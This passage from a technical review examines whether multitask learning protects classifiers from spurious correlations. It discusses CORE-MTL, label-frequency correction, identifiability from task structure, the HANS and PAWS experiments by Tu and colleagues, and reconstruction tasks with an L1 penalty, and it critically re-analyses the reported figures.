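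CORE-MTL, which Wu and colleagues built on their theorem about mixed representations, separates features into two streams. All the heads read the "semantic" stream, and none reads the "residual" stream, which is meant to hold nuisances such as lighting and texture. A decoder has to rebuild the image from both. During training, the method also combines one image's semantic features with randomly drawn residual features, decodes the result into a new image, and penalises the network if its answers get worse. Wu and colleagues prove that the increase in error after a change in the nuisances is at most a constant plus a term proportional to how far the nuisances leak into the semantic stream. They report consistent gains in overall performance, not worst-group performance, over ten other methods on three benchmarks without a change in the data and two with one.

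CORE-MTL does not keep one task from using another's features, because every task shares the semantic stream. It can only protect against features that no task needs. In a two-digit image, both digits belong in the semantic stream, so the right-digit head can still use the left digit. On Waterbirds, adding the task "is there water behind the bird?" would force the background out of the residual stream and into the semantic stream, which the bird head uses.

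*ORCA* uses an attention module to combine the features of its click and visit-length tasks instead of separating them, and relies on its reweighting of examples to limit the harm. The aim is to keep the useful transfer between the tasks, which strict separation would lose.

### Generative multitask learning: correcting for label frequencies

A developer can also train the network as usual and correct its predictions afterwards. In *Generative multitask learning mitigates target-causing confounding*, Makino, Geras and Cho (2022) assume that the labels cause the picture, and that something outside the picture causes the labels to occur together. Their example is a set of indoor photographs with the labels "hat" and "scarf". People tend to wear both in winter, so a network trained on winter photographs can use a hat as evidence for a scarf. In another season this evidence is misleading.

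The appearance of a hat or a scarf does not change with the season. Makino and colleagues therefore propose to choose the combination of labels that makes the picture most likely, instead of the label that is most likely given the picture. It is difficult to estimate the probability of a picture, but Bayes' rule gives

log p(x | y, y′) = log p(y, y′ | x) − log p(y, y′) + log p(x)

where x is the picture, y the target label and y′ the added task's label. The last term is the same for every combination of labels and drops out. Makino and colleagues then replace the joint probability of the labels by the product of the two heads' probabilities, and add a setting α between 0 and 1:

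score(y, y′) = log p(y | x) + log p(y′ | x) − α log p(y, y′)

The method predicts the combination with the highest score. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary prediction, setting α = 1 treats all combinations as equally common, and intermediate values correct for part of the imbalance.

In an invented training set, hats and scarves appear together 90 per cent of the time. For a photograph of someone who wears a hat but no scarf, the hat head gives "hat" a probability of 0.9. The scarf head, influenced by the hat, gives "scarf" a probability of 0.6.

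| Combination | Share of training set | Product of the two heads | Product divided by share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat and scarf | 0.45 | 0.54 | 1.2 |
| Hat only | 0.05 | 0.36 | 7.2 |
| Scarf only | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.2 |
| Neither | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.1 |

Ordinary prediction chooses "hat and scarf", which is wrong about the scarf. Dividing by the share (equivalent to subtracting its logarithm with α = 1) clearly favours "hat only". Any α above about 0.18 changes the answer.

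The correction reduces accuracy on common combinations. Suppose the heads output probabilities of 0.95 for the hat and 0.85 for the scarf. "Hat and scarf" then scores 1.8 and "hat only" 2.9, so the method predicts no scarf. But if the network's probabilities are accurate, 85 per cent of such winter photographs show a scarf.

In the earlier worked example, two labels agree in 90 per cent of training examples. The classifier recovers label B exactly, and B raises or lowers the log-odds for A by ln 9. Subtracting the log prior with α = 1 cancels this term, so the prediction for A depends only on the core feature.

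| α | Labels agree (%) | Labels disagree (%) | Average on training-like data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.2 | 46.1 | 93.0 |
| 0.5 | 93.9 | 67.4 | 91.3 |
| 1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |

Half the correction raises worst-group accuracy by 21 points and lowers the average by less than 2. The full correction adds another 17 points and costs 7 more. (If the network were unsure about B, the product of the two heads would only approximate the joint probability, and the cancellation would no longer be exact.)

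Makino and colleagues tested the method on two collections of photographs. The first, Attributes of People, has 8,035 images with yes-or-no labels such as "hat", "glasses" and "long hair", from which they formed three pairs of tasks. The second, a subset of Taskonomy, has 548,785 training images and two tasks: classifying the object into one of 100 classes and the scene into one of 64.

Makino and colleagues reweighted the test images to imitate a change in the label frequencies. They shuffled the frequencies of some label combinations, added noise, and sorted the resulting distributions into five levels by how much the ranking of the combinations had changed. The best value of α and the gain in accuracy over ordinary prediction both rose as the change became more severe. Across all their experiments, the correlation between the severity of the change and the best α was 0.847.

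However, they chose α knowing each test distribution, and the options included α = 0, which is ordinary prediction. The corrected method therefore could not do worse than ordinary prediction, so its gain is not evidence by itself. The steady increase in the gain with severity is better evidence. When the test distribution is unknown, they suggest using the largest α that keeps the loss of validation accuracy acceptable.

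The pattern was very similar for four kinds of network, one of which was a pair of separately trained single-task networks, so the benefit does not depend on a shared encoder. It comes from knowing how often the labels occur together, and a developer could get it by training the added task in its own network. This matters because the standard shared network was worse than the single-task baseline on many of these tasks even when the data did not change.

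Makino and colleagues report accuracy under each reweighted distribution, not worst-group accuracy. The four combinations of the two yes-or-no labels are the groups, and each reweighted accuracy is a weighted average of the four group accuracies, with weights that differ between distributions. Putting all the weight on the worst combination would have given worst-group accuracy.

The method's main practical limit is that it needs a table of label frequencies. Building the table requires training examples labelled for every task, so a developer who adds a second dataset with its own labels and no overlap can't use the method. The table also grows quickly. Object and scene classes on Taskonomy make 6,400 combinations, and twenty yes-or-no tasks make over a million. The method would have to take the logarithm of zero for a combination that never occurs, so Makino and colleagues add a small artificial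 count to every cell. On Multi-MNIST, where the training set has 10,000 images of each pair it includes, an artificial count of 1 with α = 1 would favour every missing pair by a factor of about 10,000, and the network would have to be almost certain before it predicted a pair it had seen.

### When differences between tasks reveal the features

Both methods try to limit the damage from extra tasks. *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* (Chen, Horwood and colleagues) makes the strongest theoretical case that more tasks can help, because the tasks' differing shortcuts help separate the features. Its result concerns identifiability, which here means that the data and the assumptions determine the hidden factors behind the inputs, up to their order and scale.

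The method first trains an ordinary shared network with a linear head for each task. The features this network learns may be arbitrary mixtures of the true factors. A second model then searches for the way to unmix them that cleanly separates, for every task, the causal factors, which determine the target, from the spurious factors, which follow it.

In an example with two factors and two tasks, factor 1 is causal and factor 2 follows the target in the first task, and the roles are reversed in the second. The shared network might learn the sum and difference of the factors, since its heads can easily undo the mixing. But in each task, both the sum and the difference include the factor that follows the target, so only the unmixed factors can match the description of a causal factor. If factor 2 were spurious in every task, there would be less variation to help separate the factors.

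The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- No two different settings of the hidden factors produce the same input.
- Each target is a weighted sum of its causal factors, and the spurious factors are generated from the target with a strength that varies between tasks.
- For d hidden factors, there are at least d tasks whose weights are linearly independent, so that none of them is a combination of the others.
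- The split into causal and spurious factors varies enough between tasks.
- The noise follows a normal distribution, and training reaches a unique best fit.

Chen and colleagues tested the method in simulations that met most of these conditions. With 200 tasks of 100 examples each, up to 50 factors, and inputs that were a linear mixture, the average correlation between true and recovered factors was at least 0.98. With 500 tasks and inputs from a random neural network, it ranged from 0.84 to 0.98, while the competing methods stayed at or below about 0.80. Earlier approaches based on sparsity had needed more than 100,000 tasks.

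The assumptions exclude the case in the two-digit experiments, where a hidden common cause makes the two labels agree and the left digit does not follow from the right-hand label. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not cover common causes in general. They also assume that the best predictor for each task ignores its spurious factors, but Proposition 1 implies that it uses them when the core feature is noisy.

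Recovering a feature also does not guarantee that a head will use it well. The model labels each factor as causal or spurious for each task, and in the simulations these labels were always right, so a developer could restrict each head to its causal factors. But Chen and colleagues measured only how well they recovered the factors, not worst-group accuracy or accuracy after a change in the data.

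On real data the true factors are unknown, so the paper checks whether five training runs arrived at the same ones. For 21,263 superconducting materials with 80 properties to predict, the runs agreed closely with 5 or 10 factors (correlations of 0.99 and 0.97), less well with 20 (0.85), and poorly with 40 (0.46). The paper concludes that the 80 tasks amount to only 10 to 20 independent ones. For a dataset of 134,000 small molecules with 12 properties, the runs agreed with up to eight factors. One of those properties is the gap between two energy levels that are also among the twelve, so adding it to a network that already predicts both levels gives the method no new information.

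## Sentence pairs: extra labelled datasets and the examples that break a shortcut

The experiments on digits and photographs mostly reported averages. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) tested shared networks on sentence pairs for which a known shortcut often gives the wrong answer. They used a plain encoder with one head per dataset, without the penalties or corrections of MT-CRL and similar methods. Extra labelled datasets raised accuracy on these pairs in most cases. Tu and colleagues attribute the gain to a few hundred examples already in the target task's training data.

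### Two tasks with the same shortcut

In natural language inference, a network is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies their relation as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The premise entails the hypothesis if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is. The training data are the 393,000 labelled pairs of MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference). In paraphrase identification, the network classifies whether two sentences mean the same thing. The training data are QQP (Quora Question Pairs), 364,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora.

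The number of shared words predicts the label well in both tasks. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) examined MNLI training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, and found 2,158 that support the rule "high overlap means entailment" and 261 that contradict it. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) found about 1,000 QQP pairs in which both sentences use exactly the same words, and 80 per cent of them are paraphrases. Word overlap is therefore a spurious feature in both datasets, and the pairs that contradict the pattern are minority examples.

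Both groups built a test set to expose the shortcut. HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), by McCoy and colleagues, has 30,000 pairs generated from templates. Every hypothesis consists of words from its premise, but only half of the hypotheses are entailed, so a network that always answers "entailment" scores 50 per cent. The pairs fall into three equal categories:

- **Lexical overlap.** The hypothesis rearranges words from the premise. "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors".
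- **Subsequence.** The hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. "The senator near the lawyer danced" does not entail "The lawyer danced".
- **Constituent.** The hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" does not entail "The actor slept".

The three categories and two labels make six groups. On a sample of HANS, linguists answered 97 per cent correctly and crowd workers 76 per cent. The crowd workers did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs, so word overlap does not seem to have misled them.

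PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling), by Zhang and colleagues, consists of sentence pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". Software swapped words within real sentences, and people corrected the results and judged whether the meaning had changed. PAWS-QQP uses Quora questions and has 677 test pairs. PAWS-Wiki is larger and uses Wikipedia sentences.

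Unlike HANS, PAWS-QQP is unbalanced. Only 31.3 per cent of its pairs are paraphrases, so always answering "paraphrase" would score about 31 per cent and always answering "not a paraphrase" about 69. (These figures assume that the test pairs have the same balance as the whole dataset.)

### Design and main results

Tu and colleagues used BERT and RoBERTa, two language models already trained on unlabelled text, about 16 gigabytes for BERT and 160 for RoBERTa. The main comparisons use the smaller version of each. Every figure is an average over five random seeds. Tu and colleagues trained for up to 20 passes through the data and kept the version that did best on ordinary validation data.

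For the entailment target, the added tasks were SNLI (an older entailment dataset with 549,000 pairs), QQP and 60,000 training pairs from PAWS. For the paraphrase target, they were MNLI, SNLI and the 30,000 HANS pairs. All the datasets had equal weight in the loss, and changing the weights made little difference.

| Test set | BERT, target alone | BERT, joint | RoBERTa, target alone | RoBERTa, joint |
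|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5 | 83.7 | 87.4 | 86.4 |
| HANS | 62.5 | 68.2 | 74.1 | 72.8 |
| QQP | 90.8 | 91.3 | 91.5 | 91.7 |
| PAWS-QQP | 36.1 | 45.9 | 42.6 | 51.7 |
| PAWS-Wiki | 46.9 | 52.0 | 49.6 | 57.7 |

Joint training raised accuracy on PAWS-QQP by 9.8 points for BERT and 9.1 for RoBERTa. On HANS, it raised BERT's accuracy by 5.7 points but did not help RoBERTa, whose 1.3-point drop is within the variation between runs. The larger version of RoBERTa did not improve on HANS either, scoring 77.1 without joint training and 75.7 with it. Tu and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa already learns enough from the minority examples in MNLI.

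They also write that joint training does not hurt performance on ordinary data, which is true for QQP but not for MNLI. Both networks lost about a point on MNLI (0.8 for BERT, 1.0 for RoBERTa), and the standard deviation between runs was only 0.1 to 0.3. For RoBERTa on the entailment task, the added datasets therefore slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary data and brought no overall benefit.

The gains on PAWS-QQP are larger than the noise but harder to interpret, because a network can raise its score by answering "not a paraphrase" more often. For example, Tu and colleagues trained a BERT without first pretraining it on unlabelled text. It did much worse than the pretrained BERT on ordinary QQP pairs (83.0 per cent) but better on PAWS-QQP (40.6 against 36.1).

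In PAWS-Wiki, 44.2 per cent of the pairs are paraphrases, so a network that ignored the sentences and answered "no" to a random share of the pairs would score between 44.2 and 55.8 per cent. RoBERTa reached 57.7 per cent with joint training, so at least some of the improvement must come from telling the pairs apart.

Even after these gains, the networks were poor at recognising non-paraphrases. If BERT labelled every true paraphrase in PAWS-QQP correctly, its overall scores of 36.1 and 45.9 mean that it got about 7 and 21 per cent of the non-paraphrases right. For RoBERTa, the same calculation gives about 16 and 30 per cent.

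### Two standard deviations for one result

Tu and colleagues give two different standard deviations for single-task BERT on HANS. The table comparing pretrained models has 62.5 (3.4), and the table comparing single-task with joint training has 62.5 (0.2). The discrepancy is in both the preprint and the published version.

The larger value is much more plausible. The HANS score is the mean of three category scores, which have standard deviations of 4.9, 4.8 and 1.2. The standard deviation of the mean would be about 2.3 if the categories varied independently, and about 3.6 if they rose and fell together. A value of 0.2 would require the changes in the two most variable categories to cancel almost exactly in every run.

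Other evidence points to large variation in HANS accuracy between training runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the head's initial weights and the order of the examples. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, but accuracy on non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs ranged from 5 to 55 per cent. Those pairs are one sixth of HANS, so this variation alone can change overall HANS accuracy by about 8 points.

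With a standard deviation of 3.4, the 5.7-point gain has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 10 points and a p-value of about 0.01, not below 0.001 as Tu and colleagues report. The gain is probably real, but five seeds are too few to estimate its size precisely. The PAWS-QQP results don't have this problem, because the gains are nine points or more and the standard deviations are around 1 to 2.

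### The worst category barely moved

The HANS total also hides large differences between the categories.

| HANS category | BERT, target alone | BERT, joint | RoBERTa, target alone | RoBERTa, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 75.8 | 89.5 | 88.5 | 90.3 |
| Constituent | 59.1 | 61.9 | 70.0 | 64.8 |
| Subsequence | 52.7 | 53.1 | 63.9 | 63.5 |

Most of BERT's gain comes from the lexical overlap category. RoBERTa lost 5.2 points in the constituent category. With the reported standard deviations (2.3 and 3.1), a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 60 comparisons. The table contains six comparisons, so the drop suggests harm but is not firm evidence of it.

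Each score combines entailed pairs, which are easy, with non-entailed pairs, which are hard. *Looking at the Overlooked* (Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2022) reports the two separately. After ordinary training, BERT and RoBERTa both got 98.5 per cent of the entailed pairs right, but BERT got only 29.3 per cent of the non-entailed pairs right and RoBERTa 48.2 per cent.

If accuracy on the entailed half was also 98.5 per cent in Tu and colleagues' runs, accuracy on each category's non-entailed pairs is twice the category score minus 98.5. By this estimate, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs rises from about 53 to 80 per cent in the lexical overlap category and from 20 to 25 in the constituent category, but only from 7 to 8 in subsequence, its worst group. Subsequence is also RoBERTa's worst group, and accuracy there falls from about 29 to 28 per cent. RoBERTa's accuracy on non-entailed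 constituent pairs falls from about 41 to 31 per cent.

So on HANS, the added tasks had almost no effect on worst-group accuracy for either network, even though BERT's average improved by nearly 6 points. (The estimates assume that joint training left the entailed half unchanged. If it made BERT less inclined to answer "entailment", the gains on non-entailed pairs were larger.)

*UNMASK* (2026) reports BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed pairs by category. With ordinary training, BERT scored 9.5 per cent on lexical overlap, 5.3 on constituent and 1.4 on subsequence, and 52.4 on HANS overall. Just Train Twice, which repeats the examples that a first network gets wrong, raised the three category scores to 34.2, 34.0 and 25.5. The overall score rose by only 5.8 points, to 58.2, almost the same gain as from Tu and colleagues' added tasks. Two methods can therefore raise the HANS average by similar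 amounts but have very different effects on the worst group.

(The Just Train Twice figures also imply that accuracy on entailed pairs fell to about 85 per cent, although the accompanying text puts it above 97.)

Recent work still uses HANS. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) uses it to test the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama-2, and *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) treats accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS as the key measure of robustness.

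HANS also leaves out another kind of difficult pair. Rajaee and colleagues sorted the SNLI pairs by word overlap and found that BERT used overlap as a shortcut for predicting entailment only when the overlap was complete. In that group, BERT classified 99.7 per cent of the entailed pairs and 13.3 per cent of the non-entailed pairs correctly. At 80 to 100 per cent overlap, the figures were 92.9 and 83.0 per cent.

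Networks also learn the reverse shortcut, that low overlap means no entailment. It fails on pairs such as "A couple sits in the grass" and "People are outside", where the first sentence entails the second. Among pairs with less than 20 per cent overlap, BERT got only 55.5 per cent of the entailed ones right, against 96.7 per cent of the others. Rajaee and colleagues tried three remedies, which improved accuracy on the HANS-like pairs but did little for entailed pairs with low overlap. Tu and colleagues report no results for low-overlap pairs, so the effect of added tasks on them is unknown.

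### The marginal effect of each dataset

Tu and colleagues also trained BERT with one added dataset left out at a time. The difference in accuracy from training on the full set estimates the effect of adding that dataset to the others. This comparison uses overall accuracy on HANS or PAWS-QQP, not worst-group accuracy.

| Target and test | Dataset left out | Size | Accuracy without it | Marginal effect |
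|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, HANS (68.2 with all) | QQP | 364,000 | 63.2 | +5.0 |
| | PAWS | 60,000 | 64.6 | +3.6 |
| | SNLI | 549,000 | 66.9 | +1.3 |
| Paraphrase, PAWS-QQP (45.9 with all) | MNLI | 393,000 | 42.3 | +3.6 |
| | SNLI | 549,000 | 44.2 | +1.7 |
| | HANS | 30,000 | 45.3 | +0.6 |

The estimates on HANS are rough. Without QQP or PAWS, the standard deviation between runs was about 3.6, so only QQP's effect is clearly different from zero. The data do not show that QQP helps more than PAWS. On PAWS-QQP, only MNLI's effect is clear.

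The amount of extra data does not seem to explain the pattern, because SNLI is the largest added dataset but has a small effect on both targets. SNLI is also closest to the entailment target, with the same labels and similar sentences, yet paraphrase identification apparently helped more.

QQP seems to have helped here because the core features it shares with MNLI mattered more than the spurious one. Both tasks require attention to word order and to who does what. The benefit is still somewhat surprising, because both tasks can also use word overlap, and sharing an encoder might be expected to strengthen that shortcut, based on Hu and colleagues' argument.

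Adding HANS as a task did little for paraphrase identification, although its pairs directly contradict the word-overlap rule. The same kind of data is very effective when added to the training set for its own task. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the MNLI training set, about 8 per cent of its size, and BERT then did very well on HANS without losing accuracy on MNLI. Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to QQP and raised BERT's accuracy on PAWS-QQP from 33.5 to 85.0 per cent, with no change on QQP itself. By comparison, Tu and colleagues added tasks containing about 970,000 pairs and gained less than 10 points.

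A developer who knows the shortcut and can label counterexamples for the target task should therefore start with those. Added tasks are more relevant when the developer doesn't know the shortcut or can't write the counterexamples. Even targeted examples have limits. When McCoy and colleagues added examples from most HANS templates to BERT's training data but withheld entailed sentences in the passive voice, BERT scored zero on the withheld sentences, probably because most passive sentences in its training data were not entailed.

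### The minority-example explanation

Tu and colleagues explain their results by the minority examples in the target data. They count 727 non-entailed pairs in MNLI in which every hypothesis word occurs in the premise, and 247 non-paraphrase pairs in QQP with identical words. (McCoy and colleagues count only 261 such pairs in MNLI.) A network can't easily learn from so few pairs alone. If an added task teaches the encoder to represent word order, the target task's head needs fewer examples to learn when word order matters.

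Several single-task experiments suggest that these examples matter. Tu and colleagues removed increasing numbers of the non-entailed MNLI pairs with the most word overlap. With 6.4 per cent removed, most pretrained models fell to near-chance accuracy on HANS, whereas removing the same number of random examples had little effect. BERT also took longer to learn the minority examples, with its validation accuracy on them levelling off after about ten passes through the data, compared with five for MNLI as a whole.

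The explanation also fits the results across HANS categories. About 85 per cent of the 727 pairs fall under lexical overlap, the category where joint training helped BERT most. The subsequence and constituent categories have only about 110 pairs between them, and BERT improved little on either.

It may also explain why PAWS is harder than HANS. When Tu and colleagues trained directly on about 12,000 examples of each, all models quickly reached 100 per cent on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90 per cent on PAWS. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, against 9.2 for HANS, and have more complex grammar, so a single-task network learns very little from the few minority examples in QQP.

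The most direct test removes minority examples from the training data of a jointly trained BERT model whose target task is paraphrase identification. The controls remove the same number of examples at random.

| Removed from training | PAWS-QQP accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.9 | |
| 228 minority examples from QQP (target) | 38.2 | −7.7 |
| 228 random examples from QQP | 44.3 | −1.6 |
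| 727 minority examples from MNLI (added) | 44.3 | −1.6 |
| 727 random examples from MNLI | 45.0 | −0.9 |

Removing 228 of QQP's 364,000 pairs lowered the accuracy of joint training by 7.7 points, to only 2.1 points above the single-task baseline of 36.1. Removing MNLI's minority examples had about the same effect as removing random ones. Tu and colleagues conclude that added tasks help the network learn from minority examples in the target data, but that neither they nor pretraining lets it extrapolate to patterns it has never seen.

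### What the removal test leaves open

The test shows convincingly that the target's minority examples matter, but Tu and colleagues do not report the accuracy of a single-task network trained without them, which would be a fair comparison for the 38.2 per cent. The 36.1 per cent baseline comes from a network that had all 228 minority examples. Without them, its accuracy might be anywhere between about 31 per cent (the score for always answering "paraphrase") and 36 per cent.

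If it were 36, the added tasks would contribute only 2 points without the minority examples, as Tu and colleagues suggest. If it were 31, they would contribute 7, and most of the original 9.8-point gain would not depend on those examples.

The evidence on counterexamples in the added data is even weaker. When Tu and colleagues removed 727 pairs from MNLI, the network still trained on HANS, which contains 15,000 non-entailed pairs with complete overlap, and on SNLI, which also contains some. When they left out HANS, the score fell by only 0.6 points, but the counterexamples in MNLI and SNLI remained. They never removed all of these examples at once, so their results do not rule out that the added tasks help partly by supplying counterexamples.

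The joint networks also had about three and a half times as much labelled data as the single-task ones. Tu and colleagues did not compare them with single-task networks given the same amount of extra text, or with joint networks trained on an unrelated task of the same size, so the benefit might come from more varied sentences as well as from the extra task. Quantity alone is unlikely to explain the benefit, because SNLI had only a small effect.

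Joint runs also used batches of 16 target examples, compared with 32 in single-task runs, so the joint networks updated their weights twice as often in each pass through the target data. The extra updates could help with minority examples, which take longer to learn. But in single-task training, accuracy on the difficult test sets levelled off around the tenth of 20 passes, so extra updates probably explain little of a 10-point gain.

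Rajaee and colleagues question the role of minority examples on other grounds. They studied a method that trains a network on MNLI and then on about 66,000 examples that were hard for a simpler model to learn. The method raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs from 29.3 to 55.9 per cent. Removing the HANS-like minority examples from the second stage made no notable difference, so other difficult examples must also help. However, the network had already trained on those minority examples in the first stage, so the result does not directly contradict Tu and colleagues.

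### Language models trained on many tasks

Tu and colleagues trained their networks on at most four labelled datasets. Many current language models go through instruction tuning, which trains one model on a wide range of tasks written as instructions. These models produce text from a single output layer, with no separate head for each task. If adding tasks reliably protected against shortcuts, these models should do well on examples where a shortcut fails.

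Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that instruction-tuned models still learn shortcuts when developers train them further on a narrow dataset. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (Sun and Troitskii, 2026) studied three such models on four classification datasets. Its method splits the weight changes from this further training into components and discards the weaker ones. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments, this shrank the accuracy gap caused by the shortcut by up to a factor of five and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. The models' earlier training on many tasks had evidently not prevented the gap.

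The outcome depends on the task and the kind of shortcut. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods of further training on mathematics, instruction-following and questions about documents, with spurious correlation at 10 and 90 per cent. The higher level often, but not always, reduced performance, and no method was best in every case.

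*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a reason why prior training may not be enough. The updates from further training cannot separate what causes the right answer from what merely accompanies it in the data. This agrees with Tu and colleagues' emphasis on minority examples, in which the two do not occur together.

Training on balanced target data also remains a standard of comparison. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) leave the trained model unchanged, generate edited versions of each input with different values of the shortcut, and average the model's predictions. They report that this approaches the performance of models trained on data in which the shortcut is balanced.

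*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) qualifies the claim that models do not extrapolate. It tested 15 visual question-answering models on 124 spurious patterns and found that even the best often relied on them. Training on synthetic examples of some patterns improved accuracy on others but somewhat reduced overall performance. Unlike ordinary added tasks, these examples were aimed at shortcuts.

None of these results isolates the effect of training on many tasks. To do that, researchers would have to train two versions of the same language model, one with the extra tasks and one without, then give both the same further training and test them on each group. Tu and colleagues' 2020 comparison is closer to that design, but it covers only a few added datasets and much smaller models.

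## Bird photographs and online comments: adding a reconstruction task

Tu and colleagues' figures for sentence pairs are only an indirect measure of worst-group accuracy. In a 2024 journal paper, Kulkarni and colleagues measure it directly on bird photographs, online comments and sentence pairs. Their added task is self-supervised, with the network filling in hidden words or image patches, so their results apply to labelled tasks only by analogy. But they train the same network with and without the added task and measure its worst-group accuracy each time, which the experiments on digits and photographs did not do.

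### Why reconstruction might favour core features

The argument starts from a simulation by Sagawa and colleagues, in which a classifier tends to rely on the spurious feature because that feature is less noisy than the core feature.

Now add random noise to every feature and train the network to recover the original values. In the simplest version, it recovers each feature separately by multiplying the noisy copy by a weight w. Kulkarni and colleagues prove that the best weight is

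w = (σ² + μ²) / (σ² + μ² + σₙ²)

where σ² is the feature's variance around its mean, μ² is the squared mean and σₙ² is the variance of the added noise. The numerator is the average square of the original feature, and the denominator is the average square of the noisy copy. A feature that varies much more than the noise gets a weight close to 1.

In their simulation, the core feature has a variance of 0.6, the spurious feature has a variance of 0.1, both have means of 1 or −1, and the noise has a variance of 1. The best weights are

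- core feature: 1.6 / 2.6 ≈ 0.62
- spurious feature: 1.1 / 2.1 ≈ 0.52

A classifier is likely to rely on the spurious feature because its variance is low, but low variance also leaves less to reconstruct, so the added task gives that feature less weight.

The gap between 0.62 and 0.52 is small, and a network with room for both features can use both. The gap matters more if the two weights can add up to only a small total, say 0.1. A network that always answers zero has an expected squared error of 2.70. Putting the full 0.1 on the core feature lowers the error to 2.41, while putting it on the spurious feature lowers it to only 2.50. The best choice is to put all of it on the core feature. This is why Kulkarni and colleagues insist on limiting the capacity of the shared layer.

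The spurious feature gets the larger weight instead if it has the higher variance. Swapping the two variances gives the spurious feature a weight of 0.62 and the core feature 0.52. That case is less worrying, because a spurious feature is less useful to a classifier when it is noisier than the core feature.

A difference in scale is more serious. Doubling all values of the spurious feature gives it means of 2 or −2 and a variance of 0.4. The feature remains exactly as informative about the label, but its reconstruction weight rises to 4.4 / 5.4 ≈ 0.81, well above the core feature's 0.62. The simulation excludes this case because both features have means of the same size. In a photograph, a background that covers most of the image could easily be the feature with the larger scale.

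### The simulation

Kulkarni and colleagues generated 1,000 training points, each with one core and one spurious feature. In 900 of them, the attribute behind the spurious feature agrees with the label. A shared layer multiplies each feature by its own weight and passes the results to two heads, one for the target task of predicting the label and one for reconstruction. The reconstruction task uses the same 1,000 points and is weighted ten times as heavily as the target task. The sum of the absolute weights in the shared layer is fixed at either 0.1, a tight limit, or 10, a loose one.

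| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Tight limit (0.1) | Loose limit (10) |
|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 64.15 | 48.30 |
| Target and reconstruction | 94.02 | 0.0 |

Adding reconstruction raises worst-group accuracy by about 30 points with the tight limit but lowers it by 48 points with the loose one. The tight limit also helps without reconstruction, improving the single-task network's result by 16 points.

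With the loose limit, the features do not have to compete. This explains why the added task might fail to help, but not why accuracy falls from 48.30 to zero. A score of zero means the predictions for the worst group followed the spurious feature almost entirely. The paper gives one figure for each setting and does not report the spread between runs, so it is hard to say how typical that drop is.

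The 94.02 per cent is also higher than it should be. With a variance of 0.6, the core feature falls on the wrong side of zero 9.8 per cent of the time. The four groups are equally common in the test data, so the spurious feature does not help predict the label there, and no classifier can have an expected accuracy above 90.2 per cent on its worst group. The 0.6 and 0.1 are probably standard deviations, not variances. The limit would then be 95.2 per cent, which is consistent with 94.02. The weights in the worked example would be 0.58 and 0.50, so the argument would still hold.

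### A penalty on the shared features

In a large network, no single weight in the encoder belongs to the background or to the bird. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore limit the size of the features that the encoder produces instead of limiting its weights. The full loss is

L = L(target) + α L(reconstruction) + β (‖h₁‖₁ + ‖h₂‖₁)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the lists of features that the encoder passes to the target head and the reconstruction head, and ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in a list. Penalising this sum, known as an L1 penalty, pushes many features towards zero. α controls the strength of the added task and β the strength of the penalty, and each could be about 0.37, 1 or 2.72.

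The penalty is a looser restriction than the fixed budget in the simulation. An encoder could shrink all its features together while the heads compensate with larger weights, so it would not have to weaken one feature to strengthen another. The simulation is therefore only a rough guide to the penalty's effect in practice.

The text experiments start from pretrained BERT, and the image experiments start from pretrained ViT (Vision Transformer), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The added task continues the same kind of pretraining on the target task's own examples.

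There are three target tasks:

- **Waterbirds** has its usual four groups.
- **MultiNLI** is the entailment dataset that Tu and colleagues call MNLI, but with a different shortcut. Negation words such as "never" are more common in contradictions, and three labels with or without negation make six groups.
- **CivilComments** has about 448,000 online comments, which the network classifies as toxic or not. Combining this label with mentions of eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White) gives 16 groups, which can overlap because one comment may mention several identities.

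For more detailed comparisons, Kulkarni and colleagues also made a small version of CivilComments with 13,770 training comments.

### Results beside group DRO and Just Train Twice

In the main comparison, only group DRO uses group labels in training, but all the methods use them on the validation set to choose the final model. BR-DRO (bitrate-constrained DRO) is related to group DRO, but it searches for the groups on which the model performs poorly and considers only groups with a simple description.

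| Worst-group accuracy (%) | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 61.3 | 67.6 | 85.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 67.8 | 67.5 | 85.9 |
| BR-DRO | 68.9 | 68.5 | 86.7 |
| Reconstruction and L1 penalty | 68.2 | 69.7 | 87.5 |
| Group DRO | 69.9 | 78.0 | 93.9 |

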